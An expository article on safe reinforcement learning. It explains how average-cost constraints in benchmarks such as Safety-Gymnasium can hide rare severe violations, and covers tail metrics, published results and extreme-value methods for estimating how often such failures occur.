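# Why average constraint satisfaction hides rare severe violations in safe reinforcement learning, and how to estimate their frequency

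## Constrained reinforcement learning and how a trained policy is scored

Reinforcement learning trains software to make decisions by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which records undesirable events such as collisions, and aims for high reward at limited cost. Researchers usually count a trained system as safe when its average cost stays under a fixed limit. The average can stay under the limit even when a few runs go very badly, so anyone deciding whether to deploy the system will want to know how often that happens.

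In one task from Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated test tasks, a small robot drives across a flat floor toward a marked circle. At each time step, the robot's sensors describe the current state, and the robot takes an action, such as a push forward or a turn. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, in practice a neural network. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the circle, with a bonus for arriving. At the middle of three difficulty levels, the floor has eight hazard zones, and each step inside one incurs a cost. An episode is one run, which starts with a new arrangement of the floor and is cut off at 1,000 steps. The return, R, is the sum of the episode's rewards, and the episode cost, C, is the sum of its costs.

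A designer could combine both totals into one by subtracting a penalty for each violation from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to a required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They proposed keeping the totals separate and stating safety as a constraint.

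### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formalism for this is the constrained Markov decision process, for which researchers commonly cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The constrained version adds a nonnegative cost function and a budget d. The problem is to find the policy that solves

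maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expectation, the average over endlessly many episodes run with that policy. The budget limits the expected total of an episode. It caps neither the cost of a single step nor the cost of a single episode.

Many papers discount the costs before summing them. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later events count for less. At γ = 0.99, the value in Ji and colleagues' training settings, a violation at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at the start. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses discounted targets in training but plain sums in evaluation. From here on, C always means the plain sum.

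Several standard algorithms enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, λ ≥ 0, which weights cost against reward. Training maximizes E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) over policies while minimizing the same expression over λ. In practice, two updates alternate. The first changes the policy to raise return minus λ times cost. The second estimates the mean cost from recent episodes, then raises λ if the mean is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the mean is below d. The second update uses no other information about the costs. Suppose that d = 25, that one policy incurs a cost of 20 in every episode, and that another incurs no cost in 49 of every 50 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the other. Both policies have a mean cost of 20, which is 5 below d, so λ falls equally for both. The first update also penalizes them equally, because λ multiplies the expected cost, which is the same for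 both.

Training uses estimates of that mean, and rare events make these estimates vary widely. In Ji and colleagues' settings for one common algorithm, a batch holds 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes. For the second policy above, about two batches in three would contain no costly episode and give an estimated mean of zero, while a batch with one costly episode would give an estimate of 50.

### Where the budget of 25 comes from

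In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, each kind of violation has its own channel, which is 1 on a step where the violation occurs and 0 otherwise. A step's cost is the sum of the channels enabled for the task. Ji and colleagues list violations such as entering a hazard zone, touching a pillar, and touching or displacing a fragile vase. In the locomotion tasks, where simulated bodies learn to run, a step's cost is 1 if the velocity exceeds a threshold. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the usual budget is 25. With a single channel, as in the robot task above, the budget amounts to 25 steps in a hazard out of 1,000, and C can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000.

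The convention goes back to Safety Gym, a suite that OpenAI released in November 2019. In the paper describing it, Ray and colleagues ran every episode for 1,000 steps and set d = 25 in all constrained experiments. Safety Gym itself prescribes no threshold because its makers thought the human designer should choose it. They give the value of 25 in the paragraph on hyperparameters, next to the network and batch sizes, without tying it to any estimate of tolerable harm. A policy that meets the budget therefore meets a shared convention for comparing algorithms, which is useful for research but is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

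Ji and colleagues later rebuilt the suite, whose link to its physics engine had not been maintained since 2021, and kept the cost limit of 25 in their experiments. Ray and colleagues had assigned a cost of 1 to any step with an unsafe interaction, however many kinds occurred at once. The rebuilt suite instead sums the cost channels, so a robot that stands in a hazard zone while pushing a vase incurs a cost of 2. The same limit is therefore somewhat stricter in tasks with several channels, and costs from the two suites are not always comparable.

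### Testing the finished policy

To score a policy, evaluators fix the network's weights, run the policy for tens or hundreds of episodes, total the reward and the cost of each episode, and report the two means. Ji and colleagues base their results on ten evaluation iterations over several random seeds, each of which produces a separately trained policy. In their main tables, they divide the mean cost by the limit, and any entry up to 1.00 counts as compliant. Tetteh and Fleming run 100 episodes for each trained policy, with a new layout every time.

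OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results from an open software library, gives each result as a mean with a standard deviation, as is typical. For the point-shaped robot on the task with eight hazards, the algorithm TRPO-Lagrangian has a reward of 18.51 ± 3.83 and a cost of 22.98 ± 8.45, which passes. PPO-Lagrangian, which attaches the same kind of multiplier to a different training method, has a cost of 25.80 ± 34.99 and narrowly fails. Ji and colleagues' table puts PPO-Lagrangian at 37.62 on the same task. The implementations differ, so the two figures need not agree, but with a spread that wide, a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of even the mean. The standard deviation is also hard to interpret as a measure of risk, because results pooled over seeds mix differences between policies with differences between episodes of one policy.

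That mean strongly affects how an agent is ranked. Under the rule Ray and colleagues proposed, every agent that misses the constraint ranks below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns.

Violations also occur during training, and much of the literature is about those. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement presented the suite as a way to measure progress toward agents that respect safety constraints while they learn, with a view to robots and other systems that would one day learn outside simulation. Ray and colleagues accordingly recommended reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps, alongside the final policy's return and constraint satisfaction. A budget of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that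 expected cost treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Their alternative metric, based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row, also measures safety during training.

Estimating how often severe violations will happen in use means estimating the failure rate of the finished policy. During training, each update changes the weights, so successive episodes come from different policies and no single failure rate applies to them. A frozen policy has one failure rate for a given way of generating episodes, and each new episode is an independent draw from the same distribution. Counting failures and fitting a curve to the worst episodes both require episodes drawn this way.

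### The episode cost as a random variable

Two runs of the same frozen policy will generally have different costs. In the task with eight hazards, the simulator places the robot and the objects at random positions and angles in a square three units wide. Whenever the robot reaches the target, a new one appears at a random position. Many policies also choose their actions partly at random. Tetteh and Fleming remove this randomness by always taking the policy's mean action, so only the variation in the task remains. The cost C is therefore a random variable whose distribution depends on both the policy and how episodes are generated.

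The survival function gives the probability that C exceeds a level x:

S(x) = P(C > x) = 1 − P(C ≤ x).

The curve P(C > x) gives the share of episodes whose cost C exceeds x. At x = 0 it equals the share of episodes with any cost, and it falls toward zero as x grows. Its height at large x is the frequency of very costly episodes. Since C is never negative, the area under the whole curve equals the mean cost.

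A quantile starts from a probability and returns a cost. For a level u between 0 and 1,

q(u) = the smallest x for which P(C ≤ x) ≥ u.

At least 90% of episodes, for instance, cost no more than q(0.9).

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming take its definition from a 2000 paper by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev:

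CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

CVaR(0.1) is the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, and CVaR(1) is the ordinary mean. (Some authors label the same quantity by 1 − α, so they write CVaR(0.1) as CVaR at 0.9.) Tetteh and Fleming estimate CVaR(0.1) from 100 test episodes by averaging the ten largest costs.

For example, suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is (90 × 0 + 10 × 100)/100 = 10, which is within a budget of 25. The ten largest costs are all 100, so CVaR(0.1) is 100, four times the budget. The table lists this policy between two others with the same mean and treats each set of 100 episodes as the full distribution.

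| | Cost 10 in all 100 episodes | Cost 0 in 90, cost 100 in 10 | Cost 0 in 99, cost 1,000 in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| P(C > 25) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| q(0.9) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| q(0.95) | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR(0.1) | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| P(C > 500) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

A quantile can mislead if its level is poorly chosen. At 0.9 the steady policy looks the worst of the three, and at 0.95 the policy with the single disaster still looks perfect. CVaR(0.1) reflects the disaster but averages it over ten episodes, so the result is 100, the same as for the middle policy, whose worst episode has a tenth of the cost. To tell those two policies apart by the size of their worst episodes, an evaluator needs the survival function at a high cost threshold, such as 500.

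## What a mean cost within budget leaves open

A policy with a mean cost of exactly 25 can reach a cost of 500 in as many as 5% of its episodes. That ceiling follows from Markov's inequality, which holds for any random quantity that is never negative:

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C]/a.

Episodes whose cost C is at least *a* contribute at least *a* × P(C ≥ *a*) to the mean cost, E[C]. No episode has a negative cost, so the other episodes cannot offset this contribution, and *a* × P(C ≥ *a*) is at most E[C]. With a mean of 25, up to 25% of episodes can cost at least 100, up to 5% at least 500, and up to 2.5% at least 1,000.

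The mean alone supports no tighter ceiling on the rate of severe episodes. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) describes a policy that has zero cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of L in the rest, and so meets any budget of at least 0.05L. If L = 500, the policy's mean cost is 25, and 5% is the highest rate of 500-cost episodes that this mean allows. A policy that costs 25 in every episode has the same mean but never reaches 500. A mean of 25 therefore shows only that the rate of such episodes is between zero and 5%.

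A guarantee of safety "with high probability" does not narrow this range if it bounds only the mean cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its safety constraint holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for small δ. This probability is over the randomness of the learning process, and the constraint limits only the expected cost.

### What the variance adds

An evaluator who also knows how widely costs vary can often do better. Write μ for the mean of C and σ for its standard deviation. Cantelli's inequality says that for any λ > 0,

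P(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²).

For a mean of 25 and a level of 500, λ is 475. At most 0.28% of episodes can cost 500 or more if σ is 25, 1.1% if σ is 50, and 4.2% if σ is 100. The bound reaches 5%, the same as Markov's, when σ is about 109. For larger σ, Markov's inequality gives the tighter bound.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) builds a training method on this inequality. It cites a proof that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter if the quantity may take any real value. This generality makes the bound loose. An alternative is to assume that costs follow a normal distribution. With a mean of 25 and a σ of 100, that assumption would put the chance of reaching 500 at about one in a million, compared with Cantelli's 4.2%.

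Tangri and Calliess checked the normal assumption on two simulated tasks, one with a four-legged robot on a limited battery and the other with a point-shaped robot avoiding hazards. In the typical training run, the cost limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on the first task and 5.0 on the second. Normal distributions would give violation rates on the order of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The observed rates, averaged over the second half of training, were 0.2% and 1.1%, roughly two million and 30,000 times higher. At the same distances, Cantelli's inequality allows rates of up to 2.6% and 3.8%. These bounds overestimated the observed rates, which is the safer direction, by factors of about 13 and between three and four.

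However, both inequalities require the true mean and variance, and an evaluator has only estimates from the test episodes. If those episodes happened to include no severe violation, the estimated variance can be far too small, in which case the resulting figure is no longer a valid bound.

### One severe violation in 1,000 episodes

Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 10 in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining one. In the robot task, a cost of 1,000 would mean the robot spent the whole episode inside a hazard zone. The mean is (999 × 10 + 1,000)/1,000 = 10.99. The worst tenth consists of 100 episodes, of which 99 cost 10 and one costs 1,000, so CVaR(0.1) is 19.9. Both the mean and the CVaR are within the budget of 25.

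In general, a violation of cost L that occurs with probability p contributes pL to the mean and, if p is no larger than α, pL/α to CVaR(α). Here the contributions are 1 and 10. Replacing ordinary episodes with severe ones with probability p therefore adds at most 1 to the mean and at most 10 to CVaR(0.1), so any policy whose worst tenth of episodes would otherwise average 15 or less still satisfies the constraint.

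By the same arithmetic, if CVaR(0.1) is at most 25, then at most 0.1 × 25/500 = 0.5% of episodes can cost 500 or more, a tenth of the limit that the mean gives. For a cost of 1,000 or more, the limit is 0.25%, or one episode in 400. An operator who runs 1,000 episodes a day could still see two or three such episodes daily.

These figures describe the policy's true distribution and have to be estimated from test episodes. With 100 independent episodes, the chance of seeing no severe violation is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The table gives the possible results.

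| Severe violations in 100 episodes | Probability | Estimated mean | Estimated CVaR(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 10 | 10 |
| One | 9.1% | 19.9 | 109 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 29.8 or more | 208 or more |
| True value | | 10.99 | 19.9 |

The mean cost is within budget in more than 99% of tests, including nearly all of those in which a severe violation occurs. The estimated CVaR is either about half its true value of 19.9 or more than five times too high. An evaluator who sees the single bad episode will at least reject the policy on CVaR, but nine out of ten evaluators will see nothing wrong with it.

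Cantelli's inequality does no better in practice. The policy's true standard deviation is 31.3, which gives a ceiling of 0.41% for costs of 500 or more, above the true rate of 0.1%. But in nine tests out of ten, all 100 costs are equal, so the estimated variance and the resulting ceiling are both zero. Real policies have ordinary episodes of varying cost, so the estimated variance would rarely be exactly zero, but it would still omit the contribution of the rare, severe episodes.

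### Tails measured in standard algorithms

The example is invented, and trained policies may not resemble it. The most direct evidence comes from Tetteh and Fleming, who evaluated five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. All five algorithms constrain the mean cost. Three use a Lagrange multiplier, and the other two, CPO and FOCOPS, apply the constraint within the policy update. PointGoal1 is the task with eight hazard zones described earlier, PointGoal2 is its harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot must press the correct button. The table gives the mean cost and the worst-decile cost, CVaR(0.1), from 100 episodes per policy, averaged over the available training runs.

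| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR(0.1) | CVaR(0.1) ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
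| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Across the nine combinations, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the combinations also have a mean cost of 47 or more, about twice the budget, so the ordinary test of the mean would already have rejected them. Those eight are evidence that the algorithms often fail to meet the constraint, but they do not show that the mean hides anything.

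CPO on PointGoal1 is the only combination in the table that passes on the mean but fails in the tail, with a mean cost of 19 across all episodes and 139 across the worst tenth. Since costs are never negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, or 190 here. The worst tenth therefore accounts for about 73% of CPO's total cost (139/190), compared with 24% for SAC-Lagrangian on the same task.

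Tetteh and Fleming found two more such cases in a second experiment on PointPush1, a task in which the robot pushes a box to a target. Their own algorithm, OQ-SAC, had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-decile cost of 204, while SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 8 and a worst-decile cost of 76. They report the ratio of worst-decile to mean cost for OQ-SAC as 10.2, slightly above the possible maximum of ten, presumably because they divided by a rounded mean. For both algorithms, nearly all of the cost occurred in the worst tenth of episodes.

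However, none of these three policies is much use. CPO's return on PointGoal1 was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms, and both returns on PointPush1 were around zero. In these experiments, the navigation policies that met the mean budget achieved little. This study contains no evidence of a capable navigation policy that meets the budget on average but far exceeds it in the tail, which would be more worrying.

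A low mean does not always come with a bad tail. On a task where a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 2.9, a worst-decile cost of 6.1 and a high return. Tetteh and Fleming also tried to bring the tails within budget, and succeeded on several running tasks but on none of the navigation tasks.

The share of episodes within budget can also mislead. In a test of OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with only two hazards, 94% of episodes cost 25 or less, yet the worst ten averaged 116. Six of those ten exceeded the budget, and they must have averaged at least 177 even if the other four each cost the full 25. These results come from a single training run with a slightly negative return.

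All of these estimates are rough, because each run's CVaR figure is an average of ten episodes and most combinations have three training runs or fewer, including one with a single run. For OQ-SAC on PointPush1, the worst-decile cost of 204 has a standard deviation of 139 across three runs. Averaging over runs also hides whether every CPO run met the mean budget or a run with very low cost offset one that exceeded it.

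The choice of statistic obscures the frequency of severe violations more than the small samples do. A mean cost of 139 over the worst decile could come from ten episodes that each cost 139, or from one that cost 1,000 and nine that cost about 43. One of Tetteh and Fleming's plots gives a direct count for a SAC-Lagrangian policy on PointButton1, where six of 200 episodes (3%) cost more than 250, or ten times the budget. They present the policy as representative, but it is only one policy, and the count doesn't distinguish costs just above 250 from much larger ones.

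### How often policies pass on the mean and fail in the tail

Hou and colleagues provide a rough count of policies that meet the mean budget but have a CVaR above it. To test BCPPO, an algorithm that penalizes actions whose future cost is hard to predict, they trained seven methods on five tasks with five random seeds each. Of the 175 resulting policies, 18, or about one in ten, showed this pattern. They note that most combinations of method and task did not show it.

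This CVaR is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. Each policy ran for only 20 episodes, so it equals the cost of the worst one. The 18 policies are those with a mean cost within the limit and at least one episode above it, even slightly. A policy that slightly exceeds the limit in one episode out of 20 on average would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 episodes, while one that fails disastrously once in 1,000 episodes would have a 2% chance of failing in that many. The count therefore mostly reflects fairly common excesses and gives almost no information about rare severe ones.

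The costs were artificial too. Hou and colleagues replaced the benchmark's own violations with a small charge for large actions, plus a charge of 5 or 10 on any step where the vector of the robot's sensor readings had a length above 15. They describe this as a stress test with no consistent physical meaning across tasks. They set the limits on average cost per step in various ways, and for one running task used 85% of the cost in an early trial run. On the four-legged robot's task the limit was 3.4, while for six of the seven methods the worst episode averaged below 0.8 per step. Hardly any of those methods' 30 policies could have been among the 18 cases, and a tighter limit might have changed the count considerably. The 18 cases show that the gap occurs in trained policies, but the one-in-ten proportion applies only to this setup.

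### Violations in a row

Even the full distribution of C doesn't show when costs occurred within an episode, because C is a total. A cost of 200 can come from 200 brief contacts spread over an episode or from one uninterrupted stay in a hazard zone. Tetteh and Fleming plotted the running cost of 40 episodes per task and found that the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches.

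Eckel and colleagues argue that two paths with similar total costs can differ in safety. Their example has two such paths through a simple two-dimensional world, where an agent tries to get close to the center of a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a forbidden zone. The longest unbroken series of unsafe steps is eight in one path and three in the other, and they consider the first more harmful.

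The expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) metric measures sustained unsafe behavior during a stage of training. Each episode's value is the length of its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps divided by the length of the episode. EMCC takes the largest value in each batch of episodes collected between updates and averages these maxima over the stage. A risk-focused version averages only the highest maxima, for example the top tenth.

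At the hardest level of their two-dimensional task, CPO and WCSAC (an algorithm that constrains a CVaR instead of the mean) both had a cost rate of 0.11 per training step. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so the agents differed greatly in how long they stayed in danger despite their equal average costs. Another of their comparisons is less convincing. On a Safety-Gymnasium task, TRPO-Lagrangian had about half the cost rate of SAC-Lagrangian but a much higher EMCC (0.58 against 0.21 in the last third of training). However, TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the largest of 20 values will tend to exceed a single value even if the two agents behave identically. In the first comparison, CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC one, which should have raised CPO's EMCC. CPO's EMCC was still lower, so batch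 size does not explain the difference, although the result rests on three seeds.

A training-time metric is also weak evidence about the finished policy. After training on the same hardest level, WCSAC's mean cost was 0.01, while CPO's was 8.28, above the limit of 5. This reversed their training-time ranking on the measure that matters for deployment. A low EMCC doesn't guarantee safety either. On three of the four levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone, with a final mean cost of about 9. Because it took the shortest route, its longest run of unsafe steps was short, and its EMCC was among the lowest.

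The underlying idea does apply to a frozen policy, since an evaluator can record the longest series of unsafe steps in each test episode without further testing. Whether a long series is worse than the same number of scattered violations depends on the hazard. For instance, heat damage builds up during continuous exposure, but ten separate collisions may well be worse than one long contact.

### When the mean is the right measure

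Safe reinforcement learning relies on the mean partly because expected costs can be added. The expected cost of an episode is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, however strongly the steps depend on one another. The same holds across episodes, robots and sites.

This makes the constrained problem much easier to solve. A policy's occupation measure is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that it spends in each state-action pair. Multiplying each share by the pair's cost and summing gives the expected discounted cost, up to a constant factor, and the expected reward has the same form. Finding the best policy within budget is then a linear program, which well-understood methods can solve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this result to Altman. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) also justifies using Lagrange multipliers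 by showing that, with no restriction on the form of the policy, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. If the policy is a neural network, a gap can remain, and its size depends on how well the network can represent the policies it needs.

Tail measures lack this structure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that 2023 research showed, contrary to earlier claims, that popular ways of breaking CVaR into step-by-step problems give suboptimal policies no matter how finely the problem is divided. Part of the difficulty is that the chance of ending an episode with a cost above 500 depends on the cost already incurred, which the ordinary state does not include. Tangri and Calliess had to add this running total to the state even to handle variance.

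The mean also takes fewer episodes to estimate accurately than the frequency of severe violations. In the example of one severe violation in 1,000 episodes, a test of 100 episodes gives a standard error of about 28% of the true value for the mean and 316% for the frequency. Nine in ten such tests contain no severe violation and give an estimated mean of 10, which is only 9% below the true value because the rare episode hardly affects the mean.

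Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, criticize mean-based methods for "expectation myopia", but they concede that the mean is computationally convenient and that estimates of rare events are unstable during training. Freezing the policy makes those estimates more stable, but the events are still just as rare.

The mean is the right measure for some harms, such as electricity use, where only the total matters. If a warehouse runs a million episodes of the example policy and each unit of cost is a unit of energy, the total will be close to 10.99 million, with a standard deviation of about 31,000, or 0.3%. The owner pays for the total, so it doesn't matter that one episode in 1,000 used a hundred times as much energy as the others. Wear on replaceable parts and minutes outside a comfortable room temperature are often similar.

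For the mean to be enough, harm has to be proportional to cost, so that one episode costing 1,000 is no worse than 100 episodes costing 10 each. There also have to be enough episodes for the average to settle, and whoever bears the harm has to be able to absorb a bad episode and carry on. The last condition can fail even when the cost is energy use. In the battery task used by Tangri and Calliess, each action draws on a limited supply. Energy use adds up over many recharges, but a robot that uses too much within a single charge may be stranded, even if it used little in earlier episodes.

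Other methods model harm differently. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a survival constraint based on the violation signal at each step, and uses Safety-Gymnasium, which has budgets for cumulative cost, to test how far its approach extends. Survival is the more natural model when a violation can end the operation. Adding up costs also fits injuries to people poorly, because a safe episode for one person does not compensate another for being hurt.

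In principle, a designer can make the mean reflect rare severe violations by giving them large enough costs. If a collision with a person is a million times worse than a step in a hazard zone, it should have a million times the cost. In the cleanest version, which Tangri and Calliess describe, an episode has a cost of 1 if its total exceeds a chosen limit and 0 otherwise. The expected value of that cost is exactly the probability of a violation, so a constraint on the mean becomes a constraint on the failure rate. The designer still has to decide what counts as a violation and how often is tolerable, and estimating the new mean takes many more episodes. If the tolerable rate were one episode in 10,000, a policy that failed ten times as often would still get an estimate of zero in about nine out of ten 100-episode tests.

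## Defining a severe violation and recording its severity

Before running any test episodes, an evaluator has to choose a severity score, which assigns one number to each episode, and a level *a*. An episode is a severe violation if its score exceeds *a*. An evaluator who chose *a* after seeing the results could set it just above the worst score and report no severe violations.

In the robot task with eight hazard zones, the obvious score is the episode cost C. With *a* = 500, a severe violation is an episode in which the robot spends more than half its time in hazard zones. This score suits harm that builds up with exposure, but it can miss a violent collision, which may add only 1 to C. The table compares two invented episodes under four possible scores.

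| Severity score | Three slow visits to hazard zones, 200 steps each | One collision at 2 meters per second |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 600 | 1 |
| Highest cost of a single step | 1 | 1 |
| Longest unbroken series of unsafe steps | 200 | 1 |
| Highest impact speed | 0 | 2 m/s |

The first episode is far worse by total cost, and the second is far worse by impact speed. The highest step cost is the same for both, because with a single cost channel every unsafe step has a cost of 1. An evaluator worried about collisions therefore needs a physical quantity, such as impact speed or contact force, from the simulator or the robot's sensors. If exposure and collisions both matter, it is simplest to define two events, each with its own score and level, and estimate the rate of each. The sum of the two rates is an upper limit on the share of episodes that contain either event.

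### Yes/no records and graded scores

Suppose two policies each complete 1,000 episodes without exceeding a cost of 500. The three highest episode costs are 60, 55 and 52 for one policy, and 480, 455 and 430 for the other. If the evaluator records only whether each episode exceeded 500, the two records are identical, and counting violations gives the same upper limit on the failure rate for both policies.

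The costs show that the second policy came close to 500 several times. An evaluator can estimate how often the policy will exceed 500 by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest costs and extending it past that value. Unlike counting, this method assumes that costs above 500 continue the pattern of those below. Recording a graded score is worthwhile even if the evaluator plans only to count, because the evaluator can turn the score into a yes/no record later but cannot do the reverse.

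### What extrapolation requires of a score

Near misses are informative about disasters only if both are measured on the same scale and arise in the same way. The earlier example policy, which has a cost of 10 in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and 1,000 in the other, does not meet both conditions. An evaluator could collect any number of episodes with a cost of 10 without learning from their costs that 1,000 is possible.

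A less extreme policy can have the same problem. Suppose the robot usually clips the edges of hazard zones, but in a small share *w* of episodes gets stuck inside one. Then

P(C > x) = (1 − w) × P(C > x, if not stuck) + w × P(C > x, if stuck).

If clipping episodes never have a cost above 100 and episodes in which the robot gets stuck always have a cost above 600, the probability of a cost above 500 is exactly *w*. A curve fitted to the clipping episodes describes only the first term, which is zero at 500. The costs contain no information about *w* unless the test includes an episode in which the robot gets stuck.

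Research on automated driving gives the clearest requirements for a good score. According to Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, a near-miss score needs a definite value at which a collision happens or becomes unavoidable. Equal scores should mean equal danger across situations, because the fitted curve depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. The score should also be above zero in every situation that could lead to a failure, whatever the cause.

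In the robot task, one candidate score is the farthest the robot gets past the edge of a hazard zone, in centimeters. A robot that misses a zone by one centimeter scores −1, and one that goes five centimeters inside scores 5. This score distinguishes a narrow miss from a wide one, whereas C is zero for both. However, it cannot predict how often the robot gets stuck if getting stuck has a different cause from entering a zone.

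### Problems with 0/1 step costs

When each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, many episodes can have the same total. The distributions used for extrapolation are continuous, so they give any exact value a probability of zero. This mismatch matters a great deal when costs are low, though hardly at all when they are spread over a range of several hundred. On a running task with a four-legged robot, Tetteh and Fleming report that OQ-SAC's mean cost and worst-decile cost were both 0.9. The worst episodes of each policy therefore had about the same cost as the rest, which leaves almost no tail to fit.

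Episodes tie most often at a cost of zero. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated runner must stay below a speed limit, every test episode of OQ-SAC had zero cost. On Hopper, a similar task for a one-legged robot, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 0.1 and a worst-decile cost of 1.0, so almost all episodes outside the worst tenth must have had zero cost. An episode has zero cost whether the robot ran at 99% of the speed limit or at half of it. Recording the top speed as a fraction of the limit would remove most of the ties and show how much margin remained.

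The total cost C also has a ceiling. With one channel and 1,000 steps, it cannot exceed 1,000, so a robot that gets stuck immediately has the same cost however dangerous its position. A curve fitted without regard to the ceiling may give a positive probability to an impossible cost, such as 1,400. The ceiling also depends on the benchmark's settings, since the same stuck robot would have a cost of 2,000 if episodes were twice as long. The ceiling may do little harm for a level of 500, but a level close to 1,000 would mostly measure how early in the episode the robot got stuck.

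Extrapolating from low costs to high ones is harder when costs form clusters. Tetteh and Fleming plotted the costs of a representative SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah and found separate groups of low-cost and high-cost episodes. On PointButton1, the costs were more diffuse. They used this contrast to study when training can control the tail, but it also matters for estimation. On HalfCheetah, the low-cost episodes are a poor basis for estimating how often high-cost episodes occur, so an evaluator should count the high-cost episodes directly. If *a* lies in the gap between the groups, its exact value makes little difference to the count. On PointButton1, extrapolation is at least plausible, although a continuous spread of costs does not prove that they share a cause. Each plot shows only one policy, so an evaluator should check the costs of the policy under test rather than infer their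 distribution from the task.

### Near misses in driving

According to Åsljung, extrapolation of this kind began in civil engineering, where engineers used it to work out the forces a structure must withstand over a long period. Road safety researchers adopted it later because waiting for crashes takes too long. Åsljung also notes that human drivers may have fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million kilometers, and a manufacturer cannot drive that far before every software release, but near misses are much more common.

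A widely used score is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would meet if both kept moving as they are. Smaller values are more dangerous, so analysts usually reverse the sign and treat zero as a crash. Another score, the brake threat number, is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the maximum deceleration the car can achieve. For a car traveling at speed *v* toward a stationary obstacle at distance *p*, the needed deceleration is v²/(2p). At a brake threat number of 1, the car can only just stop in time.

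Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is traveling at 20 m/s, 40 meters from an obstacle. Its time-to-collision is 2 seconds and its brake threat number is 0.63. A second car with the same brakes, at half the speed and half the distance, also has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds, but its brake threat number is only 0.31. The faster car can no longer stop in time once its time-to-collision falls below 1.25 seconds, while the limit for the slower car is 0.63 seconds. The same time-to-collision can therefore be more dangerous for one car than for another, but the brake threat number is 1 at the last moment for braking in both cases.

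This may explain why scores of the second type have done better in tests. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared a score based on the collision itself with one based on the point where a collision becomes inevitable, and found the second more robust. They then applied it to 250,000 kilometers of human driving. Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* reports that the resulting estimate of the collision rate was reasonable compared with statistics on rear-end crashes, even though the method can work from data without any collisions.

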